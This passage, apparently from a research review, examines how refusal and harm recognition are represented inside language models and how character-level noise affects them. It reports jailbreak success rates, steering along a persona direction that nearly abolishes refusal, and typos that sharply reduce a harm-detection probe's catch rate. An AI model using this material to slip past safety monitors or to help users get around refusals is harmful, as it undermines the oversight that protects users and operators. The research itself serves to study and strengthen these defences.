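where *m* is the level that both signals should reach. With *m* at 0.5, a request with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal alone. For a harmless request the penalty is max(0, *a*) + max(0, *b*), which reduces both signals. The method applies similar penalties during the reply. It also trains the model to write explicit refusals and keeps its predictions on harmless requests close to the original ones.

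The researchers tested the method on four kinds of jailbreak and compared it with training on plain example replies from the same data. The last column of the table shows results on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Harmful replies, average of four attacks | Harmful replies, code attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
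| Llama 3.1 8B, example replies | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coupling | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, example replies | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, coupling | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Coupling cut the average rate of harmful replies by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. Unlike training on example replies, it did not make the models refuse more of the harmless requests in XSTest. General ability stayed about the same.

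The method helped only a little on code prompts. Chua and colleagues point out that it amplifies a signal the model already has, and these prompts barely activate either direction. It worked better in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where it reduced harmful replies to code prompts from 68.8 to 24.2 percent. Without the method, that model complied much more often than the 8B version, which the researchers attribute to its better understanding of disguised requests.

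These results support the idea of a missing link between harm and refusal, but they don't prove it. The penalty raises both signals on harmful requests and lowers both on harmless ones without making one cause the other, and the researchers describe the coupling as indirect. The comparison with example replies isn't fully controlled either, because only the coupled models had the extra term that preserved their behaviour on harmless requests. That term alone might account for much of the difference in the last column.

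None of the tests used plain typos. Coupling should restore refusal if typos weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal intact. It should help much less if typos also weaken the harm signal, as the code prompts did.

### Is there a single refusal direction?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute the claim that one direction controls refusal. They searched for directions that met two requirements, rather than comparing averages. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusal of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones.

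The new directions had fewer side effects than the difference-of-means direction. Removing the difference-of-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a truthfulness test from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the new direction lowered it only to 56.7. So the difference-of-means direction seems to contain something besides refusal, just as the toy direction (4, 2) contained length as well as harm.

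More importantly, they found many directions that worked. Some formed a cone, which is the set of all combinations

*λ*₁**b**₁ + *λ*₂**b**₂ + … + *λ*ₙ**b**ₙ,

where the **b**s are perpendicular directions, no *λ* is negative, and at least one is above zero. If two perpendicular directions **b**₁ and **b**₂ span such a cone, then 3**b**₁ + **b**₂ and every other positive mixture also control refusal.

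Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent. Removing one direction in an early layer can change how strongly later layers represent another, even if the two began at right angles. They therefore used a stricter test, in which intervening on one direction must leave the other unaffected through the layers. They still found several refusal directions that passed.

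Cosines of 0.1 or 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions don't establish that the two signals work independently. The layer-by-layer removal experiment suggests that they don't, since refusal falls when harm recognition does. The reply-inversion test is better evidence that the signals differ, because it shows that the two directions affect the model's answers differently.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, only some of them related to safety. The directions were distinct, with the safety-related ones closest together, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The study attributes this to a core of refusal features that all the categories share, alongside other features that shape the style of each category.

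These findings are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues if "a single direction" means that changing one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off. They conflict with the stronger claim that only one direction controls refusal. If only the weaker claim holds, noise studies that measure one direction might miss part of the loss in the refusal signal, and other directions might still produce refusal.

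### Refusal and persona

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) argue that a model can compute a refusal signal and still not express it. They extracted a direction for a compliant persona by comparing the model's activations when it was instructed to be compliant and when it was instructed to be the opposite. The cosine between this direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B, so the persona direction is not simply the refusal direction reversed, which would give −1.

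When Zhong and Li added the persona direction in a late layer, Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent. But Llama actually complied in only 42.2 percent of its replies, and another 56.2 percent were incoherent or otherwise degraded. Removing the persona direction afterward brought refusal back to 96.8 percent, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6 percent. In Qwen, the same two steps lowered refusal from 69.0 to 31.9 percent and then raised it to 67.1 percent.

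The near-complete recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhong and Li removed the direction in the same layer where they had added it, before any later layer could use it, so they largely undid their own change. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and this restored Llama's refusal to 85.9 percent. Removing it four layers later restored refusal to only 49.8 percent. The persona seems to have taken effect gradually over those few layers.

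Their other evidence for a late effect comes from adding the refusal direction back. When they added it well before the persona direction, Llama refused only 2.6 percent of requests. When they added it two layers after the persona direction, the rate was 42.8 percent, and adding it again two layers later raised the rate to 65.5 percent. Later layers could therefore override a strong refusal signal in the middle of the network. The same may have happened with the reworded requests in Chua and colleagues' study, where the refusal signal was active but the model complied.

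## What does noise do to the internal signals of harm and refusal?

To refuse a misspelled request, a model has to reconstruct the damaged words, represent the request as harmful, and turn that representation into a refusal. Noise could disrupt any of these steps, and the resulting replies may look alike. Probes can help tell the failures apart, but noise also affects the probes.

### Three places where the chain can break

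Suppose one key word makes a request harmful, and a typo splits that word into unfamiliar pieces. For each point where refusal could break, the table shows how strong each internal signal should be compared with the clean request.

| What goes wrong | Signal of the rebuilt word | Signal of harm | Signal of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't rebuild the word | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| It rebuilds the word but doesn't register the harm | Normal | Weak | Weak |
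| It registers the harm but doesn't refuse | Normal | Normal | Weak |

A model that can't rebuild a damaged word will often misread the request, which is a comprehension failure rather than the asymmetry between refusal and understanding. But other words can supply the meaning, as "cake" and "oven" did for "bkae" in the earlier example. The undamaged words in a harmful request might likewise be enough for the model to answer it, even though the model needed the damaged word to recognise the harm.

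Researchers can already use a model's early layers to detect some failures to rebuild a split word. Busigin and Pinter built a probe that does this, and their measure of rebuilding is closely related to what the model predicts next. Llama 2 7B's top next-token prediction with a word split matched its prediction with the word intact 78 percent of the time for the fifth of words it rebuilt best, and 24 percent of the time for the fifth it rebuilt worst.

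Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied damage closer to real noise. They shuffled letters inside words, deleted or replaced words, or added irrelevant sentences, then put questions to five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A probe on the vector after the first layer predicted which questions a model would get wrong with an average AUROC of 0.78, which is well above chance but far from perfect. Other probes distinguished damaged text from clean text almost perfectly in the earliest layers. A model therefore has the information it would need to treat a garbled request as suspicious, whether or not it has recognised any harm.

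Even without input noise, a model can register a prompt as harmful and still fail to refuse it. *SafeDepth* (2026) examines models that skip some of their layers to save computation. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 and still drew a harmful answer. In one case, skipping layer 21 was enough to change the outcome, although the harm signal had been strong at layer 16.

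### What one typo does to a model's vectors

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi measured how far a typo moves a model's internal vectors. They took 100 harmless prompts, replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and compared the vector at the misspelled token with the vector at the same position in the clean prompt. They used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so the two versions lined up.

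The length of the vector hardly changed, but its direction turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer. When a vector of length *R* turns by an angle *θ*, its tip moves a distance of

2*R* sin(*θ*/2).

A typo moved the vector by 73 to 94 percent of its length. The vector rotated about as much in late layers as in early ones, and by similar amounts in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

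The correctly spelled tokens that followed were much less affected. About ten tokens after the typo, the rotation had fallen below 15 percent of its original size. A 50-degree rotation, for example, would have shrunk to less than 7.5 degrees, which moves a vector by at most 13 percent of its length. Two typos close together produced a rotation about 1.6 times as large as one typo. When they were further apart, the rotation began to shrink after the first typo and grew again at the second.

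The quick decay helps explain how understanding survives. A typo does most of its damage at one position, and later positions can use the rest of the sentence. The small rotation remaining at the end of the prompt could still affect refusal if the model was only narrowly going to refuse.

### A probe can fail when the model does not

David, Fomin and LeVi then tested what typos do to a probe for malicious messages. They trained it on 168,440 messages from 29 datasets, using the last-layer vector of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message. When they allowed false alarms on 1 percent of harmless messages, the probe caught 97.4 percent of the malicious ones. Adding a few errors near the end of each message, such as typos, wrong punctuation and a misplaced capital, lowered the detection rate to 85.4 percent. These errors changed an average of 3.3 characters per message.

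Noise hardly changed most of the probe's scores. The median change for malicious messages was zero, but scores for the worst-affected 5 percent fell by about 0.5 or more on the probe's 0-to-1 scale. The probe still ranked messages almost as well as before, and its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The noise hurts detection mainly at a strict threshold, which is where a company would probably run such a monitor.

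To check whether the models had also misread the messages, the researchers collected all three models' replies to 100 prompts in clean and misspelled versions. Another language model judged that the tested model had understood the same intent in 94.6 percent of 594 pairs. So the probe was often wrong about messages that the model had read correctly.

This is possible because a probe and the model can use the vector differently. A linear probe computes its score by multiplying the vector **x** by fixed weights **w**, so a typo that moves the vector by **e** changes the score by **w** · **e**. Training chose **w** to separate clean messages, and the model may rely on a different direction. The probe also reads only one position in one layer, while the model combines information from many positions and layers.

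Some of the paper's examples show that the size of a rotation doesn't reveal whether the model's behaviour will change. Asked "What is the capital of Crance?", Llama 3.1 8B replied that the user probably meant France and answered "Paris", although the typo had turned the vector at the end of the message by 44.2 degrees. In a harmful request, a few typing slips turned the vector by 31.6 degrees, and the refusal stayed word for word the same. In another, a typo in every second word turned it by 45.8 degrees, almost the same as in the "Crance" question. Llama had declined the clean version of that request in one sentence, but it answered the noisy version with a caution followed by general background information.

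That last reply is a single, fairly mild example. In the larger test described earlier, only 15 of the 27 changed decisions were towards compliance. *Latent Undertow* gives rates of 20 percent for Llama, 16 percent for Gemma and 8 percent for Qwen when every second word has a typo. These add up to about 22 pairs, so at least seven must have changed towards refusal, although the paper's wording suggests that they all changed towards compliance.

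Llama also understood the heavily misspelled harmful requests best. The judge found the intent intact in 98 percent of its replies, compared with 92 percent for Qwen and 86 percent for Gemma. These differences are small, with 49 requests per model, but Llama's decisions changed most often even though it showed no more trouble reading the requests than the other models did.

A probe trained to detect harm may instead be detecting trigger words and typical phrasing. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) cite evidence that probes for malicious input can score above 98 percent on familiar data this way, then do badly on new data. In their own experiments, they added an instruction to classify the message and read the probe after it, which improved detection on unfamiliar datasets by up to about four AUROC points (out of 100). In two of their three models, asking for a meaningless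 label, "A" or "B", helped as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so they don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

A low score from a harm probe on noisy text is poor evidence that the model failed to detect harm, because the noise may have removed only the cue the probe learned.

### Repairing the probe

Retraining the probe on noisy text can show whether the information about harm is still there. When David, Fomin and LeVi added random combinations of typos to the training data, the same kind of probe, at the same position, caught 93.8 percent of the malicious messages with typos. That was 3.7 points below its rate on clean text, whereas the original probe had lost 12.0 points. So for most of the messages that the original probe newly missed, the vector still contained enough information to identify them as malicious. This suggests that the model still registers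 harm in text with light typos, although its later processing might handle the shifted vectors as badly as the original probe did.

Another repair left typos out of the training data and changed where the probe reads. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, reads the probe at the end of that text, and then removes the text so that it can't affect the reply. By the end of the added text, the disturbance from the typos has mostly faded. This probe caught 99.3 percent of malicious messages when they were clean and 98.7 percent when they had typos.

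The researchers also tried probes that combine information from several tokens. The table shows how many percentage points of detection each lost.

| What the probe reads | Slips near the end of the message | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| The last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| An average over the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| An average over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
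| All tokens, keeping the strongest signals | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message almost removed the problem when the errors were in one place, but was the worst option when they were spread throughout the message. Weighting the tokens worked better, presumably because the probe could rely on the undamaged ones. A more complex probe at the last token lost 12.5 points, no better than the simple probe.

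These repairs work less well on unfamiliar data. When the researchers tested the single-token probe on datasets left out of its training, it caught an average of only 38.9 percent of malicious messages, even without typos. Moving it to the end of the added text raised this to 47.2 percent, but typos then lowered the rate by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 points for the original probe. The added text therefore made the probe better in general but not more resistant to noise. Reading the signal further from the request also has a drawback, since Mohammad and Bayazıt found that their harm detector became somewhat less accurate when a long stretch of harmless text followed the request.

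A chat model's template might give it some of the same protection, because the fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply also separate typos from the position where the refusal signal is strongest. But a typical template adds only a few tokens, and the disturbance takes about ten to fade. If this distance matters, typos near the end of a request should weaken refusal more than the same typos near the beginning, which would be easy to test.

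### Typos in key words and elsewhere

In those experiments, a word's position determined whether it got a typo. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Character-Level Perturbations Amplify LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, instead altered words that another model had identified as harmful. According to *Latent Undertow*, the accuracy of their probes fell from about 95 to about 80 percent on four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

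The two results use different measures, but converting detection rates to accuracy allows a rough comparison. A probe that catches 97.4 percent of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones is right 98.2 percent of the time when there are equal numbers of each. When the detection rate falls to 85.4 percent, accuracy falls to 92.2 percent. Untargeted slips therefore lower accuracy by about 6 points, and edits to harmful words lower it by about 15. This fits the idea that much of the harm signal comes from a few key words, but the models, messages and amount of editing also differed.

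The gap has two other possible explanations. The probes may have learned to detect trigger words, in which case altering those words would defeat them even if the model still recognised the harm. The position of the harmful words may also matter. English requests often put the verb and its object late in the sentence, so harmful words may tend to be near the end of the message, where typos disturb the final vector most.

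A controlled comparison would vary which word is damaged while keeping the number of edits and their distance from the end the same. In the harmless request "For my sister's party, tell me how to bake a cake", a typo in "bake" affects the task, while a typo in "tell" a few words earlier hardly matters. Moving some of the undamaged text to the end could make the distances equal. Researchers could build matched pairs of harmful requests in the same way, then measure both the model's refusals and the probe's score.

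### Do garbled words come together too late?

A model might reconstruct a damaged word only after the layers that detect harm have already processed it. This timing hypothesis would explain how the model could still understand a request but fail to refuse it, even if the noise caused no permanent loss of information.

At each layer, attention gives a token access only to what earlier tokens contained on entering that layer. If a word's representation is complete only after layer 15, layer 10 always receives an unfinished version, however much text follows.

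Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful request adds one unit of harm signal in each layer from 9 to 28, for a total of 20, and that the model refuses when the total reaches 15. If a misspelling keeps the key word unreadable until after layer 15, the first seven of those layers add nothing. The total reaches only 13, so the model complies. The later layers still receive the complete word, so the answer can be relevant and fluent.

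Published measurements are consistent with the harm signal starting to form before the model has fully recovered a misspelled word. As described earlier, Llama 2 7B recovers misspelled words best around layer 15 of 32, while the harm signal in Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers, begins to rise at about layer 8. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) reports that layer 3 responds mainly to individual words and their immediate context, layer 7 to concrete harmful scenarios, layer 11 to harmful intent and deception, and layer 15 to broader violations of safety policy. If a word is still incomplete at layer 7 or 11, those layers might not respond to it.

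These figures come from different models and methods, and no one has shown both processes in a single model on the same misspelled request. The timing hypothesis is therefore only an inference, and several findings count against it.

Models may rebuild most broken words early enough. Those with rotary position encoding, such as the Llama family, do most of the rebuilding of two-piece words in only one to five layers. Busigin and Pinter also found that a third piece delayed this by about three layers, and each further piece by less than one. By these figures, many words would be rebuilt by layer 8. But the experiments used correctly spelled words, and wrong letters may take longer to resolve. The peak at layer 15 is where the most words were readable at once, so many must have been rebuilt earlier.

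The early layers may also contribute little to recognising harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt ran their detector on one part of Llama 3.1 8B at a time. Its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 80.4 out of 100 for the first ten layers, 84.2 for the middle layers and 84.9 for the late layers. A control with random directions scored 77.2, only slightly below the first ten layers. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports a similar trend, with the accuracy of harm probes rising from 76 percent in shallow layers to 93 percent in later ones. If so, a word whose meaning emerges a few layers late would miss only the weakest part of the harm signal.

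The lasting rotation in *Latent Undertow* is harder to reconcile with late rebuilding. If the model corrected a misspelled word at around layer 15, the vector at that position should have moved much closer to its clean counterpart between layers 8 and 16. It didn't, and it was still far away at layer 31. But a vector 50 degrees from the clean one could still be closer to the right word than to any other, so the model may recover the word's identity without recovering the exact vector. In that case, the difference that weakens refusal might be permanent rather than temporary. The measurements may also have missed some rebuilding, because it happens at a word's last piece and the typo could be in an earlier one.

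The hypothesis makes predictions that a simpler account wouldn't. Among misspellings that a model understands equally well, those it rebuilds in later layers should weaken refusal more. The effect should also depend on the type of harm, with noise doing less damage to refusals about social stereotypes than to refusals of jailbreak prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that the signal crossed their threshold at about layer 7 for jailbreak prompts but only at about layer 19 for stereotypes, so the model has more layers in which to rebuild the words when the prompt is about stereotypes.

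### Copying clean states into a noisy run

Activation patching could show where refusal fails more directly than a probe can. It would copy internal states from the model's run on the clean request into its run on the misspelled one, to find which of them restore refusal.

Garg and Beck replaced vectors with clean ones in this way for ordinary questions. In the early layers, the replacement had the most effect at the positions of the damaged words. In later layers, it had more effect at undamaged positions, and eventually the effect was concentrated at the final position, where the model produces its answer. They found the same progression in a small model trained on number sequences. In its first layer, replacing a vector at a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of replacing one at an undamaged position, but by the fourth or fifth layer the undamaged positions had the larger effect.

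Fewer patching studies examine refusal itself. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Liu and Wu, 2026) tested character noise in five model families and traced the disrupted signal to roughly the last 30 percent of layers and the disruption to safety-related words. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) compared two wordings of the same message, rather than clean and noisy spellings, and found that copying late-layer states from the refused wording restored refusal in 12 of 13 selected cases.

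Garg and Beck's results show that the effects of damaged words move to the final position in late layers even when the task has nothing to do with refusal. A clean state copied in at that stage already contains everything the earlier layers computed, including any recognition of harm. Restoring refusal there shows where the decision becomes visible but may reveal little about where the problem began. The late location therefore may not mean that the model registers harm and fails only at the final step.

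Separating the possible breaks requires smaller patches and a common scale. Nguyen and colleagues use the difference *L* between the model's scores for the likeliest refusal token and the likeliest compliance token, then normalize the change. Applied to clean and noisy requests, the effect of a patch would be

(*L* with the patch − *L* noisy) / (*L* clean − *L* noisy).

If *L* is 4.6 on the clean request, −0.4 on the noisy one and 2.1 after the patch, the effect is 2.5 / 5.0, or half of a full recovery.

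One set of patches would insert the clean version of the damaged word at successively later layers. Patching at the very start amounts to correcting the typo, so refusal is bound to return. The last layer at which the patch still restores refusal serves as a deadline for the word to be ready. Asking the model what the request is about could reveal a second deadline, for understanding. The timing hypothesis predicts that the deadline for refusal comes first, and that the model finishes rebuilding the misspelled word between the two.

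Another set would restore only the harm signal at the end of the user's instruction. The most informative results would be these:

| Result in the noisy run | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The word never recovers, and inserting the clean word restores refusal | The model didn't rebuild the word |
| The word recovers, but after the deadline for refusal | The model rebuilt the word too late |
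| The word recovers in time, the harm signal is weak, and restoring that signal restores refusal | The model didn't register the harm strongly enough |
| The harm signal is normal, but the refusal signal is weak | The model didn't turn recognition into refusal |

Restoring the refusal signal alone would be much less useful for finding where the chain broke. Pushing a model along its refusal direction makes it refuse even harmless requests, so refusal would probably return no matter where the break was.

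The experiment would need controls, because a patch can cause refusal simply by disrupting the model. When Kwon replaced part of a model's state with the average state for harmful requests, refusal returned to 100 percent. The average state for harmless requests had the same effect, so the first result doesn't show that information about harm restored refusal. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) proves that patches from a clean run can't by themselves show that the clean source matters. The experimenter should therefore also insert states from unrelated requests, and apply the clean patches to harmless requests with the same typos.

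Misspellings also create a practical problem, because they often change the number of tokens, so the two runs no longer line up. In their large models, Garg and Beck left out the kinds of damage that would have caused this. An experiment on refusal could use only typos that keep the number of tokens the same, but that would exclude many ordinary ones. It would also need a large collection of requests, because only 15 of the 294 harmful pairs in *Latent Undertow* moved towards compliance. At that rate, it would take almost 2,000 pairs to find 100 cases to patch.
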